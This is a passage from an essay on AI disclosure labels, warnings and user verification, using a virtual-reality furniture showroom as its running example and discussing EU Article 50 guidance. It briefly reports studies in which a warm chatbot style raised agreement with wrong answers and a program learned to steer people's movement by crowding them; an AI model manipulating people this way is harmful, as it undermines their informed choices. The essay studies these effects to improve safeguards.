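Many AI products carry a notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, with or without that warning. The warning made no significant difference to whether they followed its advice. The experiment measured whether students followed the advice, not how much they doubted it, so some may have become more doubtful and followed it anyway.

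An experiment by Spearing and colleagues, in the same review, had a more troubling result. It tested countermeasures against AI-generated misinformation and measured the accuracy of people's beliefs and what they intended to share. A source-focused intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims.

In two experiments described earlier, Germans who learned that a clip was a deepfake lost some trust in audio-visual media as a whole, and Americans who saw edited photographs labelled as AI-enhanced still formed false memories from them. Neither experiment measured how much of a fake's influence the disclosure removed. To measure that, researchers would need one group that saw the fake with a label, one that saw it without a label and one that never saw it. If the labelled group's beliefs fell halfway between those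 of the other two, the label would have removed half of the fake's influence.

A general label probably wouldn't help much in the sofa example, because someone who learns that an AI produced the figure of 190 centimetres has less reason to believe it but no other figure to use. They may well plan around 190 anyway.

Warnings that identify where a system fails seem more promising than general ones. Cabrera and colleagues described an AI's typical failures to people doing three kinds of task, which improved error detection and appropriate reliance. In another experiment, citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. In signal detection terms, a general warning can only shift the criterion because it applies equally to every statement, while a specific warning can also improve sensitivity by helping people tell risky statements from safe ones.

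For the shop, the warning "This assistant sometimes gets sizes wrong" would be better than "AI can make mistakes". But a shop that knows about the size errors should fix them by having the assistant read sizes from the product database. Specific warnings are most useful for faults that the provider has found but can't yet fix.

### Who checks, and what they check

*The Decision to Verify* looked at what makes people check an answer. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong for three of the six. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The experiment therefore measured checking directly, as well as whether people agreed with the chatbot in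 the end.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers was mostly a matter of habit. 82 people opened at least one source that wasn't an AI on all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did on some. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, and people were more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot was actually wrong made no detectable difference.

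This suggests that a notice asking people to check important information may not help much. People who always check don't need it, and there is little sign that the others would know which answers to check. Checking may also have been more common than usual here, because everyone had installed software that recorded it and had a search button in front of them.

Opening ordinary websites did not predict more correct answers either, but asking the chatbot further questions and consulting other AI tools did. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflicted, so ordinary websites were at a disadvantage. A manufacturer's specification for a sofa should be a much better source than a page of search results about plant biodiversity.

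A warm style also roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a chatbot's wrong answer (p = 0.03). About half of them had the warm version, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. If half of people would agree with a wrong answer from the neutral version, about two thirds would agree with one from the warm version.

The paper rightly presents this as a contribution to overreliance. However, the estimated effect on agreement with *right* answers was almost as large, at 1.9 times the odds, though it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept whatever the chatbot told them, without making them noticeably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A smiling avatar could have the same effect, though this experiment had no avatar. A shop that wanted customers to check sizes might have more success by making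 its assistant less warm, though I expect few shops to try this.

### Where the label goes

Few experiments seem to have tested AI labels or warnings inside a headset. Petiot and colleagues have proposed a way to test whether visual marks help people remember which objects were virtual, but most design questions are still open.

The first difficulty is that users can look away from a label. A banner at the top of a phone screen is visible whenever the user looks at the screen, but in the showroom, a badge on the assistant's jacket goes out of view when the customer turns towards the sofa, while the assistant keeps talking. The European Commission doesn't consider information clear if people can easily miss it under normal conditions. A badge that goes out of view whenever the customer looks at the furniture might fail that test.

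The designer could instead fix the badge to the display, so that it follows the customer's gaze. But it would then cover part of every scene, and people would probably stop noticing it, an effect the Commission calls "banner blindness". The 1998 augmented-reality experiment with tanks gives another mild reason for caution, because people noticed the unexpected nuclear device more often when symbols were tied to the scene than when they were fixed to the display.

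Sound reaches the customer whichever way they are facing. The Commission accepts a spoken statement at the start of a conversation, with reminders in longer ones, but does not consider a tone enough by itself. The notice must also work for deaf customers, so a headset will usually need both sound and text.

These options suit a notice about what the assistant is, but a warning about a fact belongs on the object it describes. When the assistant gives the sofa's width, the figure could appear along the front edge with its source, such as "220 cm, manufacturer". If the system has no reliable figure, the label could read "width not confirmed". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that explicit statements that no source data exist can change what people do. The review also expresses doubt that organisations will volunteer such statements, and a shop has an obvious motive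 not to.

### A long session, and a friend who arrives late

A notice can lose its effect over time or fail to reach someone. A friend who joins the showroom ten minutes after the greeting has not heard that the assistant is an AI. Under the European Commission's reading, each person is entitled to this information at their own first interaction, so the assistant has to repeat it for the friend.

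The original customer would soon start to ignore a reminder that appeared every few minutes. Tying reminders to events makes more sense. The Commission suggests them after an interruption or when the AI changes its role. In the showroom, the assistant might repeat the notice when it stops describing furniture and starts arranging credit, and show the confirmed measurements just before the customer pays.

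People may also forget where a belief came from after they take the headset off. An email with the measurements and their sources would let the customer reread them at home and check them against the alcove.

### Would a label spoil the experience?

The information in a label may do little to weaken presence, since people who step back from a falling virtual cube already know that it isn't real. Designers may still object that labels break presence, and a label that pops up in the middle of the scene could do so.

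The same observation is a reason to doubt that labels protect people. If knowing that a scene is virtual doesn't stop people from stepping back, knowing that an AI generated the showroom may not stop the sofa from looking as if it would fit. A label could leave presence intact and also fail to make anyone check. Researchers would have to measure both presence and checking, since a high presence score after a warning wouldn't show whether the warning had worked.

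### Checking without taking the headset off

The most natural tool for the customer is a virtual tape measure. They could use it to catch the mismatch if the assistant said the sofa was 190 centimetres wide and the one in front of them was 220. They might notice without measuring, since headset users in one study of virtual houses were good at spotting errors of scale.

But if the system has also drawn the sofa at 190 centimetres, the tape measure will show the same figure the assistant gave. The customer will have checked carefully and become more confident in a wrong figure, which is worse than having no tool. A checking tool has to get its answer from outside the generated scene, such as from the manufacturer's specification, and the customer has to be able to see that it does.

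AR glasses have an advantage here because the customer can stand in the real room and measure the alcove with a tape measure, although this doesn't confirm the size of the sofa.

In a VR headset, customers should be able to open the product page beside the sofa with a touch, without closing the showroom. A pause button and a transcript would let them review what the assistant said. These features wouldn't help much with customers who behave like the 63 people who never opened a non-AI source, so the sofa's confirmed width should appear automatically.

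### Should immersive media have their own rules?

VR research supplies the best arguments for special rules. One is that a system can influence people without stating anything. The program that learned to move people across a virtual room by crowding them never told them anything, so a law about misleading claims would not apply. A showroom could likewise make a sofa seem small by putting it in a large room. Mis-experiences, such as the town hall's false gallery, raise a similar problem.

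The other argument, the one in Recital 29, is about control. A headset determines nearly everything its wearer sees and hears, and it has to track their movements to work. A system could use that tracking data to learn what each customer responds to. Someone reading a web page still sees and hears the room around them, and reveals much less about themselves.

However, the evidence that headsets make people miss more errors is weak, and text is not safe either. AI systems that used only text were more persuasive than professional canvassers. If the law treated immersive media as uniquely dangerous, companies might conclude that their text chatbots needed less care.

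It is also hard to define which devices a rule for one medium should cover. The same generated showroom can run in a headset, on a laptop or on a phone that the customer moves to look around. Audio-only glasses may influence someone in a shop more than a headset influences someone at home. A company could avoid a headset rule by showing customers the same content on another device.

The European Commission has mostly taken a middle course, applying the same duties to every medium and adding some demands on how companies carry them out in immersive settings. I think this is the right structure, because companies should have to give the correct width on any display, but the display plainly affects whether customers spot a notice.

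A provider can now satisfy much of Article 50 by showing that a notice was there, without testing whether people took it in. A regulator could ask for that test on each kind of device the provider sells for. If 190 out of 200 customers could say after a visit that the assistant was an AI, the provider could be fairly confident that at least nine in ten customers would know. The provider could also ask the same 200 people how wide they thought the sofa was, because customers might know very well that the assistant was an AI and still misjudge whether the sofa would fit.

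The harder case is an assistant that influences people through where it stands or how it arranges the room. One laboratory demonstration is too little evidence to ban such behaviour, but enough to justify keeping records of how the assistant moved and what the customer looked at, so that someone can investigate if a showroom's customers keep missing the size label.
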